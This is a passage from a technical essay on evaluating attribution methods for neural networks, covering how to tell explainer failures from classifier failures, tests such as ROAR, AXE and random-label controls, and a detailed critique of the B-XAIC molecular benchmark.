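| x₁ − 0.75x₂ | 92% | 43% | 17% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The correction removes all the importance from x₂ only if the classifier removes all of the disturbance. For the weakest classifier, the correction adds importance to x₂ because x₂ is correlated with x₁. That classifier ignores x₂, so the added importance is a false positive by both the task and the model ground truth.

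## Telling a failing attribution method from a failing classifier

Scoring an attribution against the task's ground truth tests the classifier and the explainer together. If the attribution highlights the snow instead of the wolf, the score is low whether the classifier used the snow or the explainer misrepresented a classifier that used the wolf. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem and finds it in nearly every way of evaluating explanations, including tests with human participants. If people can't predict a classifier's answers from its explanations, the explanations may be bad, or the people may not understand the data.

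Even when a network is accurate, a bad score doesn't prove that the attribution method failed, because the network may not use every relevant feature. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, gives an example from Faber and colleagues' work on graphs. If one class contains pattern A and the other contains pattern B, the network can detect only B and predict the first class whenever B is missing. An explainer that gives pattern A no importance then describes the network correctly but scores badly against a ground truth that marks A as important.

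Several further tests can help to separate the two kinds of failure, and the more conclusive ones generally take more work.

### Scoring only the inputs the classifier gets right

The easiest precaution is to leave out the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, as Yang and Kim did. A wrong prediction suggests that the classifier didn't use the relevant features properly, so a poor attribution for that input is weak evidence against the attribution method.

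Attributions differ somewhat between right and wrong predictions. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves an image network's original answer when the rest of the image is blank. Across 15 networks and 500 labelled photographs, these sets were 2.6% larger for misclassified photographs, after allowing for differences between the networks. The 2.6% appears to be a share of the whole image. On average, the sets covered about 12% of the image when the network was right and 15% when it was wrong, a relative increase of about a fifth.

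All 15 networks showed this increase, but it was much smaller than the differences between networks. For correct predictions, the average set covered 5% of the image for one network and 25% for another. A large set isn't necessarily a bad attribution. Mostly blank images are rare in training, so a network may need more pixels simply because it classifies such images poorly. For one photograph, two networks relied on sets of similar size and position, but one correctly predicted "home theater" and the other predicted "television".

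In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between models instead. Their models predicted a car's next action from the positions and movements of the objects around it. They collected two Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that predict about equally well but may use different features. One had 100 tree ensembles and the other 32 graph neural networks. They compared the models' SHAP rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings are unrelated.

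| Models | W, all predictions | W, correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Some of the increase may be due to chance. For m random rankings, W averages 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 networks but 0.14 for seven. If only a few networks were right about a scene, their W would be higher even if their rankings were unrelated. A second measure corrects for chance and compares only which features ranked near the top. By that measure, the graph networks agreed less on correct predictions than on all predictions, while correctness made little difference for the tree ensembles.

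Leaving out misclassified inputs can also make a weak classifier's explanations score higher than a strong one's. Suppose 50 of 100 images are easy and 50 are hard, and explanations pass for 90% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones for either classifier. A strong classifier gets all the easy images and 40 of the hard ones right, so 65 of its 90 explanations pass (72%). A weak one gets all the easy images but only 10 of the hard ones right, so 50 of its 60 explanations pass (83%). Scoring only the images that both classifiers get right makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out most of the hard images.

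The filter also keeps lucky guesses and predictions that are right for the wrong reason, such as "wolf" for a wolf recognised only by the snow around it. Suppose a two-class classifier recognises some inputs and guesses on the rest, and is right on half of its guesses. If its accuracy is a, then (1 − a)/a of its correct answers are lucky. That share is 5% at an accuracy of 95%, 43% at 70% and 82% at 55%, so the filter helps least when accuracy is low, which is when it is most needed.

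### Changing a feature and checking the prediction

Changing a feature can test either the classifier or the explainer, depending on who chooses the feature.

- To test the classifier, the evaluator changes a feature whose relevance to the task is known. If replacing the snow with grass turns "wolf" into "husky", the classifier uses the snow. This test doesn't involve an explainer.
- To test the explainer, the evaluator changes the features with the highest attributions and compares the effect with that of changing the same number of random features. A good explainer should find features that have a larger effect. This test uses the model ground truth, so a classifier that has learned the wrong cue doesn't automatically lower the score.

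Both tests can miss a feature when another feature is enough to produce the same output. If a spam filter flags any email that contains "free" or "prize", deleting either word from an email that contains both doesn't change the output, even though the filter uses both words. Deleting the words together as well as separately solves the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

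A more serious problem is that the altered input may look unlike anything in the training data. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, an evaluator blanks out the body of an indigo bunting in a photograph, and the network still predicts a bird. This may be because the network responds unreliably to images with blanked-out regions, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that LIME was wrong to highlight the body.

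Zhang and colleagues measured how much such inputs can distort the scores used to evaluate explainers. They set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours, so they knew the correct attribution. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colours add random signals to the count, to imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs. In the other version, they have no effect. They ranked several explainers by their agreement with the correct attribution, and again by each of three popular scores that rely on altered images. Insertion adds pixels in order of attribution, Deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N compares the total attribution of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of removing them. The table shows the rank correlation between each score's ranking and the correct one.

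| Score | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three scores did worse when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and Insertion became useless. But Insertion was not very good even without this disturbance, so unfamiliar inputs can't be its only weakness.

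Replacing a feature with a realistic alternative reduces the problem. For example, a photograph of a wolf with the snow replaced by grass is much closer to ordinary photographs than one with the snow greyed out. Replacement is usually practical when the evaluator chooses the feature, but it is harder when an explainer has highlighted scattered pixels.

### Retraining after the change

Another remedy is to include the altered inputs in training. Hooker and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The evaluator removes the highest-ranked features from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what remains. If the explainer found the important features, the new network should be much less accurate. Many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of features.

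In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced part of this result to a bias in the test. ROAR removes the features with the largest positive attributions first, so features with negative attributions stay in the image. These features often lie on the object, because a feature can support the right class but support another class even more. Suppose "cat" and "lynx" start with equal scores and a probability of 50% each. If a pointed ear adds 1 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "lynx", the probability of "cat" falls to 27%. The ear gets a negative attribution for "cat", so ROAR leaves it in place and the new network learns to recognise cats by their ears.

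Cai and colleagues reproduced the problem on three small image datasets. With 90% of features removed, gradient saliency, smoothed saliency and integrated gradients all looked worse than random under ROAR. They then reversed the test by keeping the highest-ranked 10% of features and removing the rest, so higher accuracy after retraining indicated a better attribution method. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets in this reversed test.

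The researchers treat this result as evidence for the new test because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. That is partly circular, since the test is meant to find out which explainers work. The argument about negative attributions is stronger because it doesn't depend on which explainer should perform best.

Retraining also makes it hard again to tell whether the explainer or the classifier failed, because the explainer described the original network, not the retrained one. For the network that used only the objects at the edge of its images, a perfect explainer would highlight those objects. Once they were removed, a new network could learn to use the objects in the centre and be just as accurate, and ROAR would give the explainer a poor score. The reversed test avoids this error, but the outline of the pixels it keeps can reveal the object's shape even if their content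 doesn't.

Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the last layer, to stay closer to the original network. The network then has to reuse the features it has already learned to detect. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

They used this version on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare keeping the highest-ranked features with removing them. The average difference in accuracy for integrated gradients was 21.5 points on one network but 3.3 on another with a different architecture. For a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the difference was about 30 points on both networks. An attribution method that passes on one network may therefore fail on another.

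### Recovering predictions from unaltered data

AXE, a four-step method for tabular data, works without altering inputs or retraining. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) based it on the idea that important features should help predict the classifier's output.

1. Take the n features with the largest absolute attributions for an input.
2. Find the k most similar examples in the dataset, using only those n features to measure similarity.
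3. Average the classifier's predictions for these examples.
4. Check whether the result matches the classifier's prediction for the original input.

AXE gives an explainer a better score the more often the predictions match the classifier's own predictions. Since it doesn't compare them with the true labels, an explainer can score well by identifying a shortcut the classifier relies on.

Rawal and colleagues derived AXE from three principles. An evaluation should allow explanations to differ between inputs, allow them to differ between models, and not depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They argue that scores against a fixed ground truth violate the first two. For example, a score that checks only the order of two features is the same whether a linear model's weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01. Scores that use altered inputs violate the third principle.

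The third principle matters when someone wants to deceive an auditor. A developer can build a classifier that uses a protected attribute such as race on real records but switches to a harmless rule on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then don't reveal the classifier's use of the protected attribute, and neither do scores based on similar artificial inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that AXE detected this deception every time.

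However, a feature can predict the classifier's output without the classifier using it. If a classifier uses temperature in Celsius and the table also lists it in Fahrenheit, an explainer that credits the Fahrenheit column gets a perfect score. If every wolf in the data stands in snow and no husky does, the animal and the snow predict the classifier's output equally well. Only an unusual input, such as a husky in snow, can show which one the classifier uses, and AXE is designed to avoid creating such inputs.

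A weak classifier can also lower the AXE score of an accurate explainer. If a linear model puts nearly half its weight on fifteen irrelevant features, its five most important features can't fully predict its output. When one class is rare, almost any set of features will recover the model's usual prediction of the common class, so AXE scores need to be compared with those of randomly chosen features.

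### Training on random labels

Another kind of test checks whether attributions depend on what the classifier has learned. The evaluator trains a second network of the same design on the same inputs with shuffled labels, then computes attributions for both networks on the same test inputs. The second network can't learn anything useful about the task, so its attributions should differ from the first network's. A quicker version replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers.

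Chaszczewicz describes the best-known use of these controls, by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. Only two of the explainers they tested passed fully. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) identifies these as gradient saliency and Grad-CAM. For many of the others, the attributions for a handwritten zero still traced the zero when the network was trained on random labels. Someone who saw only those pictures might have concluded that the network recognised digits, although it did no better than guessing. For some explainers, numerical comparisons found differences that were hard to see by eye.

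An explainer can also fail a check because of the images, task or network used, rather than a flaw in the explainer. The digits are white on black, and some explainers multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero for black. Such an explainer can only highlight the digit, whatever the network has learned, but it may still be informative on photographs. Chaszczewicz cites Yona and Greenfeld, who similarly argue that a failed check may reflect a particular combination of explainer, network and task. Akhavan Rahnama adds that networks can memorise random labels while extracting real structure from the inputs, in which case some similarity between the attributions is to be expected.

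Passing is also weak evidence. An explainer that computed meaningless numbers from the network's weights would pass, because its output would change with the weights.

The control is most useful as a baseline for attribution scores. Suppose an explainer has an AUROC of 0.80 on a network trained with correct labels and 0.78 on one trained with random labels. Nearly all of its apparent success then comes from the images or from biases in the explainer. If the AUROC with random labels is 0.50, the 0.80 depends on what the network learned. But the comparison only works if the network trained with correct labels is clearly more accurate than guessing. Otherwise, even a good explainer should score similarly on both networks.

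### Explaining a model whose workings are known

The strongest test gives the explainer a model that the evaluator already understands. Akhavan Rahnama considers interpretable models the only source of ground truth that avoids the blame problem. Logistic regression is the simplest case. Its output on the log-odds scale is a sum of weights times feature values,

log(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

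so the contribution of feature i to a prediction is wᵢxᵢ. Some benchmarks use the weight wᵢ alone, which is the same for every input and therefore a poor standard for explanations of single predictions.

Even here, the evaluator has to choose what a feature's contribution should measure. If a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 3 and an average of 3, multiplying weight by value gives a contribution of 6. SHAP gives 0, because it measures the difference from an average input. Both are correct for what they measure, so testing SHAP against the 6 would wrongly count its result as an error. An explainer that works on logistic regression may also fail on neural networks, the models most explainers are meant for.

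Zhang and colleagues built the networks in *AttributionLab* by hand so that they would know how a network of realistic size works. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It takes an image of coloured patches on a dark grey background and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. Every pixel in a patch matters equally, counting for the answer if it is the winning colour and against it if it is another patch colour. An explainer passes if its attributions have an F1 of at least 0.5.

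The results depended heavily on the explainers' settings. Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour and failed when it was black, a common default. With a black baseline, the grey background no longer counts as empty, so it can receive importance too. LIME works on patches of an image drawn by a separate program. It passed with two of these programs and failed with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that counted for the answer with those that counted against it.

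The network didn't learn anything, so it could not have learned the wrong cue. If the explainer fails on this network, it can't be relied on, with those settings, to work for every network of this type, but a pass shows only that it works on this one.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand, each to detect one chemical pattern in real molecules. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules. They also gave each network two alternative final steps for combining the evidence from all the atoms. One takes the strongest signal from any atom, and the other uses a smooth version of "at least one atom matches". Both give the same answers, but they produced very different attributions. With the smooth version, integrated gradients ranked every relevant atom above every irrelevant one in all the test molecules for 11 of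 the 14 patterns, compared with only one pattern when the final step took the strongest signal.

This standard is strict, since one bad molecule among thousands counts as a failure. Integrated gradients missed three patterns with the smooth version, but for one of them it got only two molecules wrong. Matuszek and colleagues traced such errors to the path that integrated gradients follows from an empty baseline to the real molecule. The path passes through inputs with fractions of atoms, where an irrelevant atom can affect the output even though it has no effect in any real molecule. For one pattern, they used this to build a second network that gives the same answers as the first but makes integrated gradients assign importance to irrelevant atoms.

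Some of the failures may occur only in hand-built networks. PGExplainer scores the connections between atoms using the atoms' final signals inside the network. In hand-built networks, many of those signals are zero whether or not the atom is relevant, so PGExplainer often can't distinguish relevant atoms from irrelevant ones. Matuszek and colleagues say it is an open question how often the failures occur in trained networks, and they advise against using WOMBAT to rank explainers.

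**Training that forces a known rule.** Kim and colleagues train their networks on data chosen so that only one rule fits. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They divide the images into up to 12 groups according to which objects are present, and a rule sets the label for each group. They test the network on new images from every group. Some groups differ by a single object, so near-perfect accuracy in every group shows which objects affect the network's answer.

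In the simple rules, one object determines the answer. For example, the answer might be 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In the complex rules, the answer depends on several objects together. In one of them, the large box determines the answer if the small box is present, and otherwise the letter does. The researchers tested ten leading explainers on two simple rules and five complex ones. They counted an explanation as successful if more than half of the attribution fell on the relevant objects.

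Most explainers succeeded on average with the simple rules, although adding an irrelevant object to the image drew some of the importance away from the relevant one. With the complex rules, average scores fell and varied more between groups. Only one explainer succeeded in every group for any of the five complex rules, and it did so for just one rule. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the worst scores further, even for the simple rules.

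The networks were almost perfectly accurate throughout, so poor accuracy can't explain the drop. This is good evidence that attribution scores can fall and spread out on harder tasks even when the classifier has learned the task well. Part of the drop may come from how the benchmark scores explanations. When the small box is missing, its absence is one reason the letter matters, but an absent box has no pixels to highlight. An explainer that assigns importance to the empty background for this reason gets a lower score.

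SMERF's networks are more like ordinary classifiers than hand-built networks are. But the evaluator knows less about them, because the checks show only which objects change the answer and not how the network processes those objects.

### Reaching a verdict

When an explainer scores poorly against the task ground truth, three questions help to decide what has failed.

1. Does changing the task's relevant features affect the classifier's predictions, while changing the irrelevant ones doesn't?
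2. Does changing the features with the highest attributions affect the predictions more than changing random ones?
3. Does the explainer find the right features in a similar model whose workings are known?

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Classifier at fault |
| Yes | No | No | Explainer at fault |
| No | No | No | Both at fault |
| No | One yes, one no | (see left) | Classifier at fault; explainer undetermined |
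| Yes | One yes, one no | (see left) | Undetermined |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined; check the ground truth and the score |

In the last row, the classifier and the attribution method both seem to work, so the problem may be the standard used to evaluate them. The stated ground truth may omit a suppressor variable that the classifier uses, or the explainer may measure a different property from the one the score is meant to test. The verdict is also undetermined when the answer to question 1 is unclear.

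Suppose a classifier is 78% accurate at labeling photographs of leaves as healthy or infected with rust, a fungus that causes orange spots. Integrated gradients has an AUROC of 0.56 for locating the spots, and only 0.58 on the photographs that the classifier labels correctly. When the same network is trained on random labels, the AUROC is 0.50.

The leaves lie on blue or white trays, and most of the infected leaves in the training set were on blue ones. When the evaluator swaps the tray colours in 200 test photographs, 38% of the predictions change. Painting over the spots with healthy leaf texture changes only 9% of predictions, compared with 7% for painting over healthy patches of the same size, so the answer to question 1 is no.

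Next, the evaluator replaces the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions with pixels from other photographs. This changes 33% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random pixels, so the answer to question 2 is yes. For question 3, the evaluator trains a network of the same design on leaf photographs in which a small printed mark determines the label, and confirms that adding or removing the mark changes the network's prediction. Integrated gradients locates the mark with an AUROC of 0.94, so the answer to question 3 is also yes.

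The classifier is at fault. Scoring the original attributions against the tray instead of the spots raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.90, which supports this conclusion. If replacing the highest-ranked pixels had changed only 9% of the predictions, the classifier would still be at fault for using the tray, but it would be unclear whether the explainer had also failed. The evaluator would then need to repeat the second test with more realistic replacements before trusting integrated gradients on this network.

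## A worked evaluation on seven molecular tasks of rising difficulty

Results from real networks are rarely as clear as those in the leaf example. The B-XAIC benchmark is a useful case to follow in full because its tasks range from very easy to hard. Proszewska and colleagues published it in 2025 and have since revised it. They trained six networks, scored many explainers on them and compared those scores with the networks' F1. They then tried to find out whether the poor explainer scores were due to the networks or the explainers.

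### The molecules and the questions

The researchers started with ChEMBL 35, a public database of about 2.5 million drug-like molecules. They removed invalid and duplicate entries and sampled 50,000 molecules, favouring those with rare patterns. *NICE* (2026), a later study that uses four of the tasks, gives the split as 40,000 training, 5,000 validation and 5,000 test molecules.

Each task is a yes-or-no question. A chemical rule supplies the correct answer and the list of relevant atoms.

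| Task | Does the molecule contain... | Share "yes" | Relevant atoms, where present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | a boron atom? | 2% | 4% |
| Phosphorus | a phosphorus atom? | 13% | 4% |
| Halogens | bromine, chlorine, fluorine or iodine? | 56% | 6% |
| Indole | a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring? | 37% | 31% |
| PAINS | a structure that often causes false alarms in drug screening? | 33% | 34% |
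| Ring count | more than four rings? | 30% | 64% |
| Large rings | a ring of more than six atoms? | 6% | 50% |

A network can solve the first three tasks by checking atoms one at a time. The other four are structural, so the network has to combine information from many atoms.

Because a rule determines every label, a classifier can in principle reach 100% accuracy on all seven tasks. A network that scores lower has too little data, an unsuitable design or imperfect training. The benchmark therefore doesn't test attributions on tasks where the labels are unpredictable.

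### Which networks learned the tasks

In each layer, a graph network updates its description of every atom using the descriptions of neighbouring atoms, so after several layers each description reflects a larger part of the molecule. GCN averages the neighbours' information, GIN adds it up, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The evaluation also includes ProtGNN, which compares a molecule with typical examples it has learned, with one version built on each of the three networks.

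The table shows weighted F1 in percent. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by how common each answer is. The last column shows the approximate score of a classifier that always gives the more common answer.

| Task | GCN | GAT | GIN | ProtGNN + GCN | ProtGNN + GAT | ProtGNN + GIN | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.9 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 97 |
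| Phosphorus | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 81 |
| Halogens | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 41 |
| Indole | 88.3 | 67.3 | 98.3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 95.8 | 49 |
| PAINS | 79.9 | 65.0 | 92.9 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 54 |
| Ring count | 87.3 | 82.9 | 99.6 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 83.5 | 58 |
| Large rings | 91.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 92 |

GIN had the highest score, or tied for it, on every task. On PAINS, ProtGNN with GAT did no better than always answering "no".

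The scores for large rings look good only because large rings are rare. GIN's score of 93.0 is about one point above the score for always answering "no", and its accuracy of 92.4% is below the 94% that always answering "no" would achieve. Its unweighted F1, which counts both classes equally, is only 70.0. Together these figures imply that GIN finds about 55% of the molecules with a large ring and has an F1 of about 44 for the "yes" class. The first version of the paper reported that GIN's F1 exceeded 98% on every task, but its own table shows lower scores for PAINS and large rings.

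More data would probably not help GIN much. With 5,000 molecules, its F1 was 82.8 on PAINS and 86.9 on ring counting. With 50,000, it reached 92.9 and 99.6, but doubling the dataset to 100,000 raised PAINS only to 93.2. On large rings, F1 stayed between 92 and 93 at every size. Proszewska and colleagues ran this comparison to choose a dataset size, so they looked only at the networks' performance. Scoring the explanations at each size would have been a good test of whether estimation error makes attributions worse.

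### How well the explainers did on the best network

The benchmark uses the outlier test for null inputs and AUROC for molecules in which some atoms are relevant. The table gives the results for GIN. Proszewska and colleagues give exact scores for PAINS and large rings, and the average for the other five tasks can be calculated from their overall averages.

| Explainer | Null inputs passed: PAINS | Large rings | Other five | AUROC: PAINS | Large rings | Other five |
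|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 39% | 48% | 54% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Guided backpropagation | 32% | 40% | 43% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 7% | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 21% | 60% | 51% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| GNNExplainer | 68% | 67% | 68% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GraphMask | 64% | 65% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SubgraphX | 99% | 99% | 92% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
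| PGMExplainer | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients during backpropagation. SubgraphX searches for an important connected group of atoms. PGMExplainer randomly alters atoms and tests which alterations are associated with a change in the prediction.

Gradient-based methods were usually better at finding the pattern but often singled out atoms when there was no pattern to find. Integrated gradients passed on only 7% of the null inputs for PAINS. Normally distributed noise would pass on roughly two-thirds of molecules of this size, even allowing for chance variation in the quartiles, so chance can't explain such a low rate. The strictness of the test doesn't explain it either. Doubling the margin beyond the quartiles, from 1.5 to 3 interquartile ranges, raised the average pass rate of integrated gradients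 over all tasks from 39% to 70%, but this was still the lowest of the ten explainers.

An explainer that fails this test may still be correct by the model ground truth. A molecule without a full PAINS structure can contain most of one, and a network may give those atoms a lot of weight even when it correctly classifies the molecule as negative. An explainer that highlights them would be describing the network correctly. Proszewska and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition for a reliable explanation, but this holds only if the network gives equal weight to all the atoms of a null molecule.

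The null scores for large rings also come from very few molecules. Only 1.35% of molecules count as null inputs for this task, or about 68 of the 5,000 test molecules, presumably because a molecule with small rings still has rings for the network to check. With a sample this small, a pass rate of 38% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Other researchers' scores on B-XAIC may not be comparable. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) describes the null score as the percentage of atoms that are outliers. A molecule with one outlier among 35 atoms would score 3% by that definition, but it fails the original test outright.

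Some AUROC values changed a lot when the researchers revised the paper, although the pass rates on null inputs hardly changed. GraphMask's average for GIN rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. PGExplainer, which scores bonds, rose from 0.37 to 0.72. It had ranked relevant bonds below irrelevant ones, but after the revision it was the best explainer at finding the relevant ones.

The changes fit a scoring rule that takes the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each molecule, so that a fully reversed ranking gets a perfect score. This rule raises the average score of random rankings from 0.5 to about 0.76 when one atom in 35 is relevant, and to about 0.58 when a third to a half of the atoms are. GraphMask's scores of 0.60 on PAINS and 0.58 on large rings are almost exactly what random rankings would get.

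The rule can't apply to every explainer, because FastDnX still averages 0.44 on PAINS. But if it applies to most of those in the table, then PGMExplainer and SubgraphX are also close to chance on PAINS and large rings, and their high overall ranking comes from the null inputs.

The researchers rank explainers by the average of the null score and the AUROC, so an explainer can rank high without distinguishing between atoms. One that gave every atom the same value would pass every null input and have an AUROC of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Only three of the 14 explainers tested on GIN beat that: PGMExplainer (0.87), SubgraphX (0.84) and Deconvolution (0.80), a relative of guided backpropagation. Gradient saliency, which is much better at locating PAINS structures, averages 0.68. For bonds, no explainer beat 0.75 on GIN.

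### Do more accurate networks get better explanations?

Proszewska and colleagues compared each network's F1 with the same average of the two explanation scores. The table gives the correlation for each task. The intervals were calculated on the assumption that each correlation comes from six networks.

| Task | Range of weighted F1 | Correlation, atoms | 95% interval for six networks | Correlation, bonds |
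|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 97.0–100.0 | 0.05 | −0.79 to 0.83 | |
| Phosphorus | 95.5–100.0 | −0.13 | −0.85 to 0.76 | |
| Halogens | 98.7–99.9 | 0.20 | −0.73 to 0.87 | |
| Indole | 67.3–98.3 | 0.80 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.02 |
| PAINS | 54.3–92.9 | 0.50 | −0.52 to 0.93 | −0.27 |
| Ring count | 68.7–99.6 | 0.93 | 0.49 to 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Large rings | 91.0–93.0 | 0.73 | −0.20 to 0.97 | 0.14 |

The networks' F1 scores hardly differ on the atom tasks, so we would expect low correlations there even if accuracy mattered equally on every task. We therefore can't conclude from these correlations that accuracy matters only on hard tasks.

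Suppose that explanation scores rise with F1 at the same rate on two tasks and have the same amount of unrelated variation. If the correlation is r on the first task, and the standard deviation of F1 on the second task is u times as large, the correlation on the second task is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

On indole, r is 0.80 and the standard deviation of F1 across the six networks is 12.7 points. On boron the standard deviation is only 1.3 points, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.1 and the expected correlation is 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.18 for phosphorus and 0.05 for halogens. The correlations on boron, phosphorus and halogens are therefore not evidence for or against a link between accuracy and explanation quality.

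The paper doesn't state how many points each correlation uses. It could be six, one per network, or 72, one per combination of network and explainer. Six is much more likely. All explainers applied to one network share that network's F1, so F1 can't account for the differences between them. With 72 points, a correlation of 0.93 would require those differences to make up at most 13% of the variance (1 − 0.93²). Yet for GIN alone, the explainers' averages over all tasks range from 0.41 to 0.87.

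With six points, even a high correlation is very uncertain. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.80 and n = 6, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z is −0.03 to 2.23, which converts back to −0.03 to 0.98 for r. Only the interval for ring counting excludes zero. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the method assumes the six networks are independent, and three of them are versions of ProtGNN built on the other three.

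The correlation of 0.73 for large rings is especially fragile. Five of the six networks have weighted F1 scores within 0.6 points of one another, and the sixth, GIN, is 1.35 points above the best of them. The correlation therefore depends mostly on whether GIN has good explanation scores.

The paper also doesn't state whether the correlations use weighted or unweighted F1, and the choice could reverse the interpretation of the boron task. Weighted F1 on boron lies between 97 and 100. Unweighted F1 ranges from 62 for ProtGNN with GAT to nearly 100 for GCN, because the ProtGNN versions miss many of the rare boron molecules. If the correlations use unweighted F1, the value of 0.05 on boron is real, though weak, evidence that explanation quality doesn't follow accuracy on this task.

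Some of the published F1 figures are also inconsistent with the accuracy figures. On PAINS, ProtGNN with GIN has a weighted F1 of 85.9 but an accuracy of 74.4%. Given how common PAINS structures are, no set of predictions with that accuracy can reach that weighted F1, so the two figures must come from different training runs.

Each of the three standard networks also appears inside a version of ProtGNN, so the two can be compared more directly. The table shows F1 averaged over the seven tasks and the explanation score averaged over the ten explainers applied to every network.

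| Network | F1 alone | F1 in ProtGNN | Explanation score alone | Explanation score in ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92.4 | 83.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GAT | 86.4 | 84.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GIN | 97.7 | 93.2 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In all three pairs, the ProtGNN version is less accurate but has a slightly higher explanation score. The standard networks rank in the same order by F1 and by explanation score. Much of ProtGNN's gain comes from null inputs. Guided backpropagation has a pass rate of 51% on null inputs with GCN and 90% with ProtGNN built on GCN, but its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.64.

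A network that has learned little may respond almost equally to every atom, which produces even attributions and a high null score. Averaging the null score with the AUROC can therefore give a classifier a higher score because it failed to learn. The first version of the paper was more informative on this point because it analyzed the two scores separately. It found that they were much less strongly linked to F1 for null inputs than for inputs with the pattern.

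### Were the networks or the explainers at fault?

Proszewska and colleagues initially argued that explainers do badly even on simple tasks where GIN is highly accurate. They suggested that this happens because graph networks pass information between neighbouring atoms, which blurs the source of a signal. If so, the problem lies partly in the network. An atom next to the pattern may carry information about it, so an explainer that highlights this atom may be correctly identifying what the network used.

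The researchers also acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee their networks relied on the intended chemistry. Matuszek and colleagues make the same objection to B-XAIC, which is one reason they set their own networks' weights by hand. In their revised paper, Proszewska and colleagues test their networks in three ways.

Leaving out the molecules that GIN misclassified made little difference. On PAINS, gradient saliency's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.80. For integrated gradients, the AUROC stayed at 0.69 and the pass rate on null inputs was still 7%.

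This result would be much the same even if the misclassified molecules had very poor attributions. GIN misclassifies about 7% of molecules in the PAINS task. If the attributions for those molecules were no better than chance, removing them would raise an AUROC of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

Deconvolution's reported AUROC of 0.44 for all predictions on PAINS is probably a mistake, perhaps a figure left over from the first version. It makes Deconvolution look like an exception, because the score rises to 0.70 when only correct predictions are counted. But if the 93% of molecules classified correctly average 0.70, the average for all molecules can't be below 0.65. A score of 0.44 is also too low to fit Deconvolution's reported mean of 0.81 and standard deviation of 0.09 over the seven tasks.

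The test is more informative for large rings. GIN misses nearly half of the molecules with one, so the filter removes many of them, yet gradient saliency stays at 0.70 and guided backpropagation at 0.75. This suggests that the attributions locate the ring about equally well whether or not GIN classifies the molecule correctly. The inference fails if the score also covers molecules with only small rings, because GIN classifies most of those correctly.

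When the researchers replaced the relevant atoms with carbon, F1 collapsed, though less so on PAINS. This is good evidence that the networks use the right atoms on the simplest tasks, where, for example, changing a boron atom to carbon removes the whole pattern.

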